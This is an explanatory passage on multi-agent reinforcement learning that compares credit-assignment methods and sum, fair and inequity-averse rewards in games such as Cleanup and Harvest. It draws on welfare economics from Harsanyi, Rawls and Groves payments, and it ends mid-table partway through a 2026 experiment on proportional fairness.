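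Despite the name, a lazy agent under the sum reward would earn more if it learned to contribute, but it has had too little experience to do so. A free-rider, by contrast, gains by leaving the work to others. Putting one learner in charge of every agent doesn't necessarily help, since Sunehag and colleagues saw lazy agents under that arrangement too. They also note that the problem gets worse as the team grows.

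### Dividing the credit

The usual remedies replace the shared total with a measure of each agent's contribution. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of three agents clearing a warehouse. The table shows how many pallets each possible group can move.

| Agents at work | Pallets |
|---|---|
| 1 alone, or 2 alone | 10 |
| 3 alone | 4 |
| 1 and 2 | 26 |
| 1 and 3, or 2 and 3 | 16 |
| All three | 36 |

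Under the sum reward, every agent gets 36 when all three work. Agent 3 gets 26 when it stays at home, so its reward contains the information it needs, but only as the difference between two large numbers.

The difference reward does the subtraction for the agent. It is the total minus what the total would have been if the agent had taken some default action, here staying at home:

D_i = total − total with agent i's action replaced by the default.

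For agent 3 this is 36 − 26 = 10, and for agents 1 and 2 it is 36 − 16 = 20 each. In the noise model above, the other agents' payoffs appear in both totals and cancel, so an agent in a group of a hundred needs no more trials than an agent on its own. This assumes the designer can compute the second total with the same chance events as the first, which is easy in some simulators and impossible in a real warehouse.

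An early form of the difference reward was called the wonderful life utility, after the film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. In lecture slides on the method, Vidal recommends using the agent's average action as the default where possible.

The three difference rewards add up to 50, although the team shifted only 36 pallets, because each agent gets full credit for gains that required several agents. The excess doesn't affect learning, because each agent only compares its own possible actions. The amount subtracted from the total doesn't depend on what the agent does, so switching actions changes its difference reward by exactly as much as it changes the total. Garrido-Merchán proves that a common-payoff game therefore keeps the same pure equilibria and improving moves when difference rewards replace the total. The objective is still total welfare, but any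 bad equilibria also remain, such as the one in which both hunters go after hare.

This proof covers a single joint action, and designers can easily lose the property in longer games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone cleans the river. An agent that cleans at step 100 changes nobody's payoff at that step, so its difference reward is zero. When another agent eats a resulting apple at step 150, the cleaner's current action makes no difference to that apple, so its difference reward is again zero. The cleaner gets credit only for apples it eats itself, so a difference reward computed one step at a time makes the utilitarian agent selfish again. To avoid this, the designer has to compare everything that follows the action with everything that would have followed the default. A method called COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients) does this with a learned estimate of the team's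 future return.

#### Shapley credit

The difference reward imagines each agent as the last to join. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of how coalitions should divide their gains, averages over every order in which the agents could have arrived. For agent 3 the calculation runs as follows:

1. In two of the six orders it arrives first and adds 4 pallets.
2. In two it arrives second, after agent 1 or agent 2, and adds 16 − 10 = 6.
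3. In two it arrives last and adds 36 − 26 = 10.
4. The average is (4 + 6 + 10)/3 = 6.67.

Agents 1 and 2 get 14.67 each, and the three credits add up to the 36 pallets the team shifted. The Shapley value is the only rule that always divides the whole return, treats interchangeable agents alike, gives nothing to an agent that never makes a difference, and adds up correctly across separate tasks. It takes a lot of computation because each agent's credit depends on every possible group of the others, which means 4 groups with three agents, 64 with seven and 32,768 with sixteen. Methods based on it usually sample some of the orders.

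These properties are attractive for sharing out a bonus, but an agent that learns from its Shapley credit no longer maximises the total. Suppose going to work lowers agent 3's welfare by the equivalent of 8 pallets. If the other two are working, agent 3 raises the total by 10 − 8 = 2 by joining them. Its difference reward is also 2, so it goes to work if it learns from that reward. Its Shapley credit for working is 6.67 − 8 = −1.33, against 0 for staying at home, so if it learns from the credit it stays at home, and the total is 26 instead of 28. The credit is too low because it includes cases in which the others are absent, even though both are working.

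#### Learned decomposition

Both of these credits require someone to know what would have happened otherwise. Value decomposition estimates the division from experience instead. Sunehag and colleagues give each agent its own network, which values the agent's actions on the basis of what that agent observes, and add the outputs:

Q_total = Q₁(o₁, a₁) + Q₂(o₂, a₂) + … + Qₙ(oₙ, aₙ)

where o is an agent's observation and a its action. During training, the algorithm compares only the sum with the team's actual return, and the correction flows back into each network. An agent thereby gets credit according to how well its own observation and action predict the team's return, as *Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* (2023) puts it. After training, each agent picks the action with the highest value in its own network. Because the total is a plain sum, these separate choices also maximise Q_total.

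A learned credit depends on how the rest of the team behaves during learning. Suppose each agent in the warehouse works at random half the time while the networks learn. The best additive fit then credits agent 3 with 6.5 pallets for working, which is the average of what it adds to each of the four possible groups of the other agents (4, 6, 6 and 10). If the others work nine times out of ten, the credit rises to about 9.2, and it approaches the difference reward of 10 as they get closer to always working.

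| Credit when all three work | Agents 1 and 2, each | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared total | 36 | 36 |
| Difference reward | 20 | 10 |
| Shapley value | 14.67 | 6.67 |
| Additive fit, everyone works half the time | 14.5 | 6.5 |

Value decomposition leaves the utilitarian objective unchanged, since the networks are still trained to predict the total, but it restricts which totals they can represent. Garrido-Merchán gives a two-agent game in which both receive 8 if they both choose the first action, 0 if they both choose the second, and −12 if they differ. The best additive approximation is wrong by 8 in every cell, and more data can't correct it. The agents still pick the right actions in that game, but in the climbing game, where the best outcome of 11 lies next to penalties of 30, an additive fit to random play leads both agents to the safe third action and a reward of 5. A later method,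 QMIX, replaces the plain sum with any function that rises with each agent's value, but such functions still can't represent the rewards in the first game.

### Cleanup and Harvest

Cleanup and Harvest have become the standard simulated environments for testing larger groups. Both are grid worlds in which an agent receives a payoff of 1 for eating an apple, and in both the harm or benefit to the group comes long after the act that causes it. HarvestPatch, described in the previous section, is a variant of Harvest.

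In Cleanup, apples grow more slowly as waste builds up in the river, and above a threshold none grow. An agent gets no reward for cleaning and can't eat apples while it is at the river, so a selfish agent does best by staying in the field while another agent cleans.

In Harvest, how quickly an eaten apple grows back depends on how many other apples are nearby. In the version in *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of nine such environments, an apple returns with probability 0.025 per step if at least three others are nearby, 0.005 if there are two and 0.001 if there is one, so the average wait is 40, 200 or 1,000 steps. If there are none, it never returns. An agent that eats the last apple in a patch therefore gains 1 immediately, but the group loses everything the patch would have produced.

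Cooperation in Cleanup requires at least one agent to do something unrewarding, while in Harvest it requires every agent to refrain from doing something rewarding.

### Guilt and envy as early signals

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, tried to solve both games without the sum reward. They dismissed group reward as ineffective because of lazy agents, citing Sunehag and colleagues, and gave their agents an aversion to unequal payoffs instead. The idea comes from a model of human behaviour by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. Each agent's reward is

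u_i = r_i − (α/(N − 1)) × Σ max(e_j − e_i, 0) − (β/(N − 1)) × Σ max(e_i − e_j, 0)

where the sums run over the other agents j. The first penalty applies when others are ahead, and Hughes and colleagues compare it to envy. The second applies when the agent itself is ahead, and they compare it to guilt. Agents in these games rarely eat at the same moment, so the formula compares recent earnings e instead of payoffs at a single step. At each step the old value of e shrinks by a constant factor and the new payoff is added to it. Every agent can see everyone's recent earnings.

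The groups had five agents, each with a view of 15 × 15 cells, and every agent learned separately with a policy gradient method. Agents could also fire a beam that fined whoever it hit. The strongest results came from an envy weight of α = 5 and a guilt weight of β = 0.05. If one agent has recent earnings of 9 and the other four have 1 each, guilt lowers the leader's reward by 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 per step. Envy lowers each of the others' rewards by (5/4) × 8 = 10 per step, the reward for ten apples.

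In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents settled into a pattern in which two consistently cleaned, and they collected far more than agents that learned only from their payoffs. Guilt helped only a little in Harvest. Envy did not help in Cleanup, but it helped a great deal in Harvest, even when only one agent in five had it. The envious agent fined those who ate too much, which made the apples last.

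Hughes and colleagues attribute these results to timing. An agent that overeats in Harvest harms the group over hundreds of steps, so a learner can hardly connect the harm to the overeating. But the overeater immediately gets more reward than the others, so the penalty for inequality, or the fine from an envious neighbour, is immediate too. They call this an early warning system. To test the explanation, they delayed the inequality penalty, and its benefit disappeared. This is good evidence, because delaying the penalty changes when agents receive it far more than it changes their incentives.

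The early warning is useful only where inequality coincides with harm to the group. Two agents that strip an orchard at the same speed incur no penalty for guilt or envy. An agent that cleans full-time in a productive group earns less than the others and incurs the envy penalty, even though the total reward may be as high as possible. The fines in Harvest also lower the agents' actual rewards, and Hughes and colleagues call this way of reaching cooperation grossly inefficient. Their agents therefore pursue a different objective from the utilitarian one. A designer might want theirs for reasons of fairness, but here it served as an aid to learning.

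Designers can provide an early signal without changing the objective. In potential-based shaping, they assign a number Ψ to each state and add γΨ(new state) − Ψ(old state) to the reward at every step. Over an episode, all but the first and last values of Ψ cancel, so the additions don't change which policies are best as long as Ψ is zero at the end. In Cleanup, Ψ could rise with the share of the river that is clean. An agent's reward would then rise as soon as it cleaned, and everyone would lose the gain as waste built up again. Garrido-Merchán notes that with several learners the equilibria stay the same, though the agents may end up in a different one. Shaping gives agents feedback sooner, but it doesn't separate one agent's cleaning from another's.

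### Cleanup and Harvest under the sum reward

Hughes and colleagues did not report runs with group reward in their main comparison, but later researchers have. Guo and colleagues trained groups of agents on each agent's own payoff, on the sum of all payoffs, and on three mixtures in between. These five rewards differ in how much another agent's payoff counts relative to the agent's own, from 0 for the selfish reward to 1 for the sum. The table gives the average return for five of the nine environments.

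| Environment | 0 (selfish) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 (sum reward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Harvest: Closed | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |

The sum reward beat the selfish reward in all nine environments, often by a wide margin, so the claim that group reward is ineffective was too strong. In Harvest: Open, it multiplied the return by six, and no mixture did as well. The same is true of Gift Refinement, where tokens become more valuable when agents give them to each other.

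Clean Up is the exception. Selfish agents got nothing, utilitarian agents got 970, and agents that counted the others' payoffs at half the value of their own got 1,780. The standard deviations were 90 and 340, so the gap of 810 is unlikely to be due to chance. Since every apple counts equally towards the total, the mixed agents did better at the utilitarian objective than the agents trained on it.

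Guo and colleagues attribute the gap to credit assignment and lazy agents. But the utilitarian agents were evidently not lazy about cleaning. Their groups cleaned about 110 polluted tiles, compared with about 107 for groups trained on the best mixture, yet they ended up with little more than half the apples. They may have cleaned at the wrong times or harvested poorly. Poor harvesting would fit the noise model. A selfish agent that eats an apple gets an unmistakable reward of 1. Under the sum reward, the agent is also rewarded for apples that others eat, so it has to work out which rewards it caused. A mixed reward makes an agent's own apples easier to distinguish again.

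Value decomposition did badly in Clean Up, although it should help with credit assignment. Agents trained with it cleaned only about 14 tiles, hardly more than the 9 cleaned by selfish agents. In this version, at least three agents have to clean before apples grow, so the value of cleaning depends on who else is cleaning. A plain sum of separate values cannot express that dependence. Agents trained with a shared critic, a network that receives every agent's observations during training, cleaned the most, at 134 tiles, but this method was less stable in some of the other environments.

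With only two agents, a central learner can play Cleanup well. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) trained a single learner to control both agents and maximise their joint reward on small maps of 7 × 7 and 10 × 10 cells. They used its result as an approximate upper bound, and both selfish and inequity-averse agents fell well short of it. Their own agents, which learn to reward each other out of self-interest, came close, with one cleaning while the other harvested and rewarded it. Yang and colleagues rule out the central learner as a general solution because it doesn't scale easily to large populations and independent parties may refuse to adopt it.

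### Sharing the reward by degrees

If the sum is the right objective but a poor teacher, a designer can start with individual rewards and move to the sum later. OpenAI did this with OpenAI Five, a team of five agents that learned to play the video game Dota 2 and beat the reigning world champions in 2019. A parameter called team spirit, τ, set each agent's reward to

(1 − τ) × its own reward + τ × the team's average reward.

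According to OpenAI's 2018 announcement of the system, team spirit (τ) rose from 0 to 1 during training. The weight on an agent's own reward therefore fell from 1 at the start to 0.6 when τ was 0.5 and 0.2 when τ reached 1. At that final setting, each agent receives the team's average reward, which is equivalent to the sum reward for the team. OpenAI reasoned that low team spirit reduces noise early on, while the agents are still learning how to move and fight, and that only the final setting matches what the designers want.

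The schedule is sensible, but the team's victories are weak evidence for it because they also depended on an enormous amount of training and many other design choices. The reward was also not utilitarian beyond the team. OpenAI subtracted the opposing side's average reward, so the five agents gained from their opponents' losses.

Willis and colleagues ask how far the sharing has to go. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, they estimate the self-interest level, the largest share of its own payoff that each agent can keep while cooperation is still everyone's best choice, for three environments from Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent tests. Nobody can read this level off a payoff table in games with thousands of steps, so they let agents learn and look for the point at which selfish behaviour gives way:

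1. Train one agent alone, then add others one at a time up to the full group. Each learns from its own payoff, so the group usually ends up behaving selfishly.
2. Let the agents exchange a small part of their rewards and continue training.
3. Raise the exchanged part in stages until everyone has an equal share of the total.
4. Find the stage with the highest total. The self-interest level is the largest share kept at any stage whose total isn't significantly below that.

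The test is demanding because the agents start with selfish habits. If they abandon those habits at a given level of exchange, cooperation probably doesn't depend on a lucky start. Each stage lasted 9,000 episodes of 2,000 steps, and Willis and colleagues repeated the whole process with five random seeds.

In Commons Harvest, a version of Harvest with seven agents, groups of up to four learned restraint when each agent was rewarded only for its own payoff. With five or more, the agents stripped the patches and total reward collapsed, because each agent bore too little of the harm from its own overeating. The next table shows the results for groups of seven as agents shared more of their reward. With seven agents, an equal share is 1/7, or about 0.14.

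| Share of own payoff kept | Commons Harvest total | Clean Up total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |

The self-interest level is between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up. Agents therefore had to give away about 70% of their payoffs in the first and 75% in the second. Even at a level of 0.25, an agent in a group of seven counts its own payoff twice as heavily as anyone else's. The same mixture did best in Guo and colleagues' Clean Up runs, if their groups also had seven agents, as in their published example. In Harvest, however, Guo and colleagues got the best results from the full sum. The two teams used different maps and training, so neither figure applies to every version of Harvest.

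One of the selfish agents in Clean Up became a full-time cleaner after the exchange began. It ate no apples and got its reward from its share of what the others earned by eating them.

In the third environment, Externality Mushrooms, sharing rewards unexpectedly reduced the total slightly. Five agents choose between red mushrooms, which give 1 to the eater; green ones, which give 2 divided among everyone; blue ones, which give 3 divided among everyone else; and orange ones, which destroy the red. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones gains later when others eat the new ones. Cooperation was therefore in each agent's own interest despite the apparent dilemma, and sharing rewards only added noise. Agents failed to learn that cooperation benefited them only when they had not practised in smaller groups first.

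Willis and colleagues also trained groups of seven agents that had previously practised only alone, skipping the gradual stages. In both dilemmas the full sum led to cooperation, but agents at the self-interest level did best. Willis and colleagues suggest that giving each agent a larger stake in its own payoff makes credit assignment easier and discourages laziness, though they did not test this explanation separately. In Commons Harvest, the seven utilitarian agents achieved a lower total than a single agent did alone in the same orchard.

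The estimates are rough. With five seeds, they can depend on the statistical threshold. Willis and colleagues counted a total as worse if p was below 0.1, and the 0.29 stage in Clean Up had p = 0.06. At the more common threshold of 0.05, the range for Clean Up would be 0.29 to 0.33, the same as for Commons Harvest. The stages also always ran in the same order, so agents that shared more had trained for longer, and some of their improvement may come from the extra training. Because the method relies on what agents learn, it can't fully distinguish a game that rewards selfishness from one in which cooperation is hard to find. Agents with a better learning algorithm might cooperate while keeping a larger share.

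## Comparing utilities and dividing the total

The totals in Clean Up and Harvest count every apple equally, whoever eats it. This assumes that an apple is worth the same to each agent and that it doesn't matter who gets it. A small allocation problem shows why each assumption matters. Robot A delivers parcels, robot B cleans rooms, and they share a charger. If a controller gives A priority, A's payoff is 9 and B's is 1. If it makes them take turns, each gets 4, because switching wastes time.

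| Rule | Priority (9, 1) | Turns (4, 4) | Priority, B's payoffs × 10 (9, 10) | Turns, B's payoffs × 10 (4, 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 8 | 19 | 44 |
| Product | 9 | 16 | 90 | 160 |
| Minimum | 1 | 4 | 9 | 4 |

With the original payoffs, the sum favours priority, while the product and the minimum favour turns. Suppose B's designer awards 10 points for a clean room instead of 1. B behaves as before, because multiplying all of an agent's rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best for it. The rooms and parcels are the same too. Yet the sum now favours turns and the minimum favours priority. Only the product still favours the same option, turns, because the change multiplies its value for both options by ten.

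### What each rule has to compare

When the controller moves from priority to turns, A loses 5 of its points and B gains 3 of its own. To add these up, the controller needs an exchange rate. Turns has the higher sum whenever one of B's points is worth more than 5/3 times as much as one of A's. To maximize the minimum, the controller has to know which robot is worse off, so it compares levels of utility instead of gains and losses. It switches to priority once one of B's points is worth more than four of A's.

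The product needs no exchange rate, but it does need a meaningful zero for each agent. If B's designer adds 10 points a day for being switched on, the payoffs become (9, 11) and (4, 14). Priority still has the higher sum, 20 to 18, but now it also has the higher product, 99 to 56, and the higher minimum. Negative payoffs, such as the fines in Harvest, make the product useless, because two large losses multiply to a large positive number.

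In the matrix games, one designer wrote every payoff, which fixed the exchange rate between the agents' rewards and the zero point of each. This stops working when the rewards come from separate companies or are supposed to represent different people. Watching the agents doesn't reveal the exchange rate, because a selfish agent acts the same way whatever the scale of its rewards.

If each agent's payoffs are rescaled so that its worst available outcome counts as 0 and its best as 1, the controller's choice no longer depends on the units the designers used, but it can depend on plans that the controller rejects. If leaving both robots uncharged gives 0 to each, priority scores 9/9 + 1/4 = 1.25 and turns scores 4/9 + 4/4 = 1.44, so the controller chooses turns. Adding a plan that gives A nothing and B 20 raises the top of B's scale to 20. Priority then scores 1.05, turns 0.64 and the new plan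 1, so the controller switches to priority.

In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist Ng defends comparing utilities between people by using Francis Edgeworth's idea of the just perceivable increment of happiness. If this increment is the same size for everyone, it can serve as the common unit. That is a substantial assumption, but the unit at least refers to something in the person. A robot's reward has no such unit, because its designer can multiply the reward by ten without changing which differences the robot can detect.

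### Agents that report their own rewards

The exchange rate becomes a practical problem when the controller has to ask the agents for their payoffs. Suppose it adds up the reports and picks the plan with the highest total. If B honestly reports 1 for priority and 4 for turns, the controller picks priority and B gets 1. If B reports 10 and 40 instead, the controller picks turns and B gets 4. A can respond by reporting 90 and 40, and both agents can keep inflating their reports without limit.

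Agents can manipulate the other rules with different lies. Under the minimum, A can report that turns would give it only 0.5, which makes priority look better for the worse-off robot. Under the product, B can report 0 for priority, which reduces that option's product to zero. So a rule doesn't make agents honest just because its result stays the same when an agent multiplies all its utilities by a constant.

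Groves payments, named after the economist Theodore Groves, remove an agent's incentive to lie about its payoffs. The controller picks the plan with the highest reported total, then pays each agent the total the others reported for that plan. A selfish agent therefore receives its own true payoff plus the others' reported payoffs, which is in effect the sum reward. The controller maximises this same total if the agent tells the truth, so the agent can't gain by lying, whatever the others report.

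Paying every agent this much is expensive. The usual version therefore subtracts the best total that the others could have had without the agent, which the agent's own report can't influence. With honest reports it works out as follows:

1. The controller chooses priority, for a total of 10.
2. Without A, the controller would have chosen turns, and B would have had 4 instead of 1. A pays 3 and keeps 6.
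3. Without B, the controller would still have chosen priority. B pays nothing and keeps 1.

If B reports 10 and 40, the controller chooses turns, which lowers A's payoff by 5. B has to pay that 5 but gets a true payoff of only 4, so it ends up with −1. A's income of 6 under honest reporting is also a difference reward, as in the previous section, because it equals the total of 10 minus the 4 possible without A.

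A serious limit of these payments is that A's 3 has to leave the group. If nobody else benefits from it, the robots end up with 7 between them, less than the 8 they would have had by taking turns. If the payment went to B instead, B would gain by overstating its value for turns. Reporting 5.9 instead of 4 would still leave priority with the highest total but raise A's payment to 4.9. In general, no choice of Groves payments sums to zero in every case.

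Agents can also beat the scheme by colluding. Suppose A would lose 5 under turns, while B and a third robot C would gain 2 each, so that priority has the higher total. If B and C both claim a gain of 10, turns wins. Neither pays anything, because turns would have won even without its report. The proof that an agent can't gain by misreporting on its own also assumes that the controller finds the true maximum. If the controller has learned an imperfect policy, an agent may be able to get a better result by misreporting.

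Most importantly, Groves payments don't provide the missing exchange rate between utilities, because they assume that everyone values the payment currency equally. If B's designer multiplies its rewards by ten and the robots pay in reward points, B can truthfully report 10 and 40 and pay 5 to gain 30. When people pay in money, the scheme adds up how much each person would pay, so a rich person's mild preference can outweigh a poor person's urgent need.

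### Harsanyi's argument for the sum

By the 1950s, many economists had given up adding utilities because they saw no sound way to measure or compare them. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, revived the sum by starting from choices between gambles. His aggregation theorem has three premises:

1. Each person's preferences between gambles satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so each person acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility number.
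2. The preferences of an observer who judges on behalf of society satisfy the same axioms.
3. If every person is indifferent between two gambles, the observer is indifferent too.

It follows that the observer's utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant:

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

If the observer must also side with anyone whose preference nobody opposes, all the weights are positive.

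The product of utilities illustrates why rules other than the sum fail. A coin toss between (9, 1) and (1, 9) gives each person an expected utility of 5, the same as a plan that gives (5, 5) for certain. Each person is indifferent between the two, so by the third premise the observer must be too. An observer who multiplies the utilities after the toss breaks that premise by valuing the toss at 9 and the certain plan at 25. An observer who multiplies the expected utilities values both at 25, but this makes the toss better than either of its possible results, which are each worth 9. The axioms in the second premise rule this out, because a mixture of two equally good results can't be better than both.

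One can reject the second premise for this reason. The economist Peter Diamond argued that tossing a coin to decide which of two people gets an indivisible benefit is fairer than just giving it to one of them, even if society considers it equally good for either to have it. Anyone who agrees with Diamond can accept the first and third premises without accepting the sum.

Even with all three premises, the theorem falls short of utilitarianism, partly because the premises don't make the weights equal. Equal weights would mean little anyway while each person's utility scale is arbitrary. If we multiply B's utilities by ten and divide B's weight by ten, the observer's choices stay the same. The weights express how one person's utility compares with another's, and the theorem provides no method for setting them.

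The economist Amartya Sen raised a deeper criticism, which Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, traces to the claim that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory is ordinal, meaning that its numbers only put gambles in order, whereas a utilitarian needs amounts of welfare. Taking the square root of every expected utility would keep each person's gambles in the same order, but the robots' payoffs would become (3, 1) and (2, 2), and the sums would tie at 4. With cube roots, taking turns would have the higher total, 3.17 to 3.08. Expected utility is a convenient way to represent the preferences, but that doesn't make it a measure of how well someone's life is going.

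Greaves (2016) replies in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism* that the critics assume "well-being" already refers to one precise quantity. If it doesn't, they can't object that Harsanyi measured something else, and his numbers are as good a way as any of making the word precise. This is a fair answer to Sen's point, but it doesn't produce the weights.

Designers of learning agents have already settled Sen's question by treating payoff as welfare, but they still have to choose how much weight each agent's payoff gets. The sum reward sets every weight to 1, which Harsanyi's premises allow but don't require.

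### One person's gain and another's loss

The philosopher John Rawls objected to adding up people's utilities even where they are perfectly comparable. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he argued that utilitarianism extends to a whole society the reasoning by which one person accepts a loss today for a larger gain tomorrow. This reasoning is sensible for one person, who bears the loss and enjoys the gain, but in a society the loss and the gain may fall on different people. Rawls concluded that utilitarianism doesn't take the distinction between persons seriously.

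The sum reward makes this extension literally. Apart from discounting, its training objective adds payoffs across agents in the same way that it adds them over time. A robot that can earn either 9 on Monday and 1 on Tuesday or 4 on each day has good reason to choose the 9 and the 1. If the 9 goes to agent A and the 1 to agent B, the total is the same, but B gets 3 less than under the equal split and nothing in return.

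A utilitarian can answer that B's loss does count, at its full value of 3, and that ignoring A's larger loss from taking turns would be the real failure to respect a person. Harsanyi's argument also favors priority, because someone with an equal chance of being A or B would expect 5 from priority and 4 from turns. Rawls, too, imagined people choosing without knowing their place in society, but he denied that they should treat every place as equally likely, and thought they would make the worst position as good as possible. The disagreement, which arithmetic can't settle, is about whether impartiality between people is the same thing as a gamble for one person.

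This objection matters less where agents can transfer payoffs. If A takes priority and gives B 4 of its 9 points, both have 5, which is better for each of them than taking turns. The objection is strongest when agents can't make such a transfer or don't make it. Machine-learning papers often call the rule that maximises the lowest return Rawlsian. Rawls's own principle concerned how a society's main institutions distribute goods such as income and opportunity, and it doesn't involve comparing utilities.

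### When the next unit is worth less

Utilitarians usually reply to the charge that they neglect distribution by arguing that the more someone has, the less another unit adds to their welfare. Suppose two people can receive either 9 and 1 units of food or 4 units each. If the utility of an amount x is √x, the unequal division gives 3 + 1 = 4 and the equal one gives 2 + 2 = 4, so the totals are the same even though the equal division wastes 2 units of food. If utility is instead ln x, which flattens out faster, the unequal division gives 2.20 + 0 = 2.20 and the equal one gives 1.39 + 1.39 = 2.77, so the equal division has the higher total utility.

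*Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, an essay hostile to this argument, describes how Edgeworth and Arthur Pigou used it to support progressive income tax. It then recounts the economist Lionel Robbins's reply that such arguments compare different people's utilities and so rest on an ethical judgement. Each extra dollar may be worth less to a person than the one before, but it doesn't follow that a dollar is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one.

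The argument for equality requires everyone to have the same utility curve. Suppose the first person gets twice as much utility from any amount of food, so that their utility is 2√x. The unequal division then has the higher total utility, 7 compared with 6. If the two could divide 10 units freely, the total would be highest with 8 for the first person and 2 for the second. Someone who gets less out of food, perhaps because of an illness, would receive less of it for that reason. Even with diminishing utility, maximising the sum favours equality only as a means to a higher total.

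The reply also does not apply automatically to the experiments, where the payoffs already stand for utility. An agent's hundredth apple adds as much to the sum reward as its first. A designer can treat apples as a resource and apply a curve to them, but the curve must take the agent's accumulated return as its input. Taking the square root of each step's reward changes nothing when every apple gives a reward of 1, because the square root of 1 is 1.

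### From the total to the worst-off

Engineers who share out bandwidth in communication networks use a family of such curves, called α-fairness. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to each agent's expected return x and add up the results:

U(x) = x^(1−α)/(1 − α) for α other than 1, and U(x) = ln x for α = 1.

At α = 0 this is the sum of the utilities. At α = 1 it is the sum of their logarithms, known as proportional fairness. This ranks outcomes in the same order as the product of the utilities (Nash welfare), since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. As α grows without limit, only the worst-off agent matters. The last column of the table shows how much one more unit for A adds to welfare at (9, 1), relative to one more unit for B.

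| α | Priority (9, 1) | Turns (4, 4) | Relative value of A's next unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sum) | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| ½ | 8 | 8 | 1/3 |
| 1 (proportional fairness) | 2.20 | 2.77 | 1/9 |
| 2 | −1.11 | −0.50 | 1/81 |
| No limit (minimum) | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The tie at α = ½ is the square-root case again, and any higher α favours taking turns. A utilitarian can read α as how quickly extra resources lose their value, while an egalitarian can read the same formula as giving priority to those who have less. Rescaling B's returns affects the choice at every α except 1, so most α-fair objectives require an exchange rate between the agents' returns, just as the sum does. An α-fair objective never rises merely because somebody loses, whereas the inequity penalty of Hughes and colleagues can make an agent prefer such a loss.

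*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* defines proportional fairness directly, as an allocation from which any change produces percentage gains and losses that add up to zero or less. Neither of the robots' plans meets this definition. Moving from turns to priority, for example, raises A's payoff by 125% and lowers B's by 75%. If the controller can mix the plans, it can use priority on 4 days out of 15 and turns on the rest, which gives A an average of 5.33 and B an average of 3.2. Switching from this mixture to priority every day would raise A's average by 69% and lower B's by 69%, and switching to turns every day would lower A's by 25% and raise B's by 25%, so the changes add up to zero in both cases. The mixture also has the highest product of the two payoffs, about 17.1.

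Maximising total utility never requires a mixture of policies, because a mixture can't have a higher total than the better of its parts. This is a practical form of the coin toss from Harsanyi's theorem. A fair learning algorithm may therefore have to randomise or alternate between policies where a utilitarian one could always use the same policy.

Another family of welfare functions ranks the agents from worst-off to best-off and gives the most weight to the worst-off. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) trains agents with this kind of function, called a generalised Gini welfare function. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, priority scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 9 = 4.2 and turns scores 4. Turns scores higher once the larger weight exceeds 5/8. The function satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle, under which moving utility from a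 better-off agent to a worse-off one raises welfare, as long as the amount moved is less than the gap between them. Such a transfer doesn't change the sum. The principle doesn't settle the choice between the robots' plans, because switching from priority to turns takes 5 from A and gives B only 3.

Siddique and colleagues note that maximising the minimum utility has the opposite weakness and can be very wasteful. If a third plan gave A 100 and B 3.9, the plan that gives them 4 each would still rank higher.

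Dividing welfare more fairly sometimes leaves the total unchanged. In the battle of the sexes game, two players want to go out together, but one prefers a film and the other a ballet. The film gives them payoffs of 2 and 1, the ballet gives them 1 and 2, and going separately gives both nothing. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dodwadmath and Maghsudi, 2025) uses this game to motivate a mediator, an additional learning agent that decides who moves first. Over two rounds, the players get 4 and 2 if the same one always leads, or 3 each if they alternate. The total is 6 in both cases, so rewarding the mediator with the sum of the payoffs gives it no reason to alternate the leader, while rewarding it with the lower of the two payoffs does.

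The example also shows why fair objectives can be harder to learn. Whose turn it is depends on what each player has received so far, so Dodwadmath and Maghsudi include past rewards in the mediator's observations. A utilitarian controller doesn't need that history, because another point adds the same amount to the total whoever gets it.

### What fairness cost in training

With exact optimisation, maximising a fair objective can never produce a higher total than maximising the sum. In the charger problem, choosing to take turns lowers the total from 10 points to 8. Two experiments from 2026 report no such loss, a result that reflects how agents learn as much as it reflects fairness.

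*Altruism and Fair Objective*, published in February, compared maximizing the sum of returns with proportional fairness in Clean Up. Seven agents, each with its own networks and a view of 11 × 11 cells, played episodes of 100 steps. The baseline used MAPPO, a common multi-agent policy gradient method, to train the agents on the sum of everyone's returns. The fair version used the same method with the sum of their logarithms.

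| Objective | Apples eaten by the group | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | about 40 | about 0.8 |
| Proportional fairness | about 120 | low, within 0.05–0.2 |

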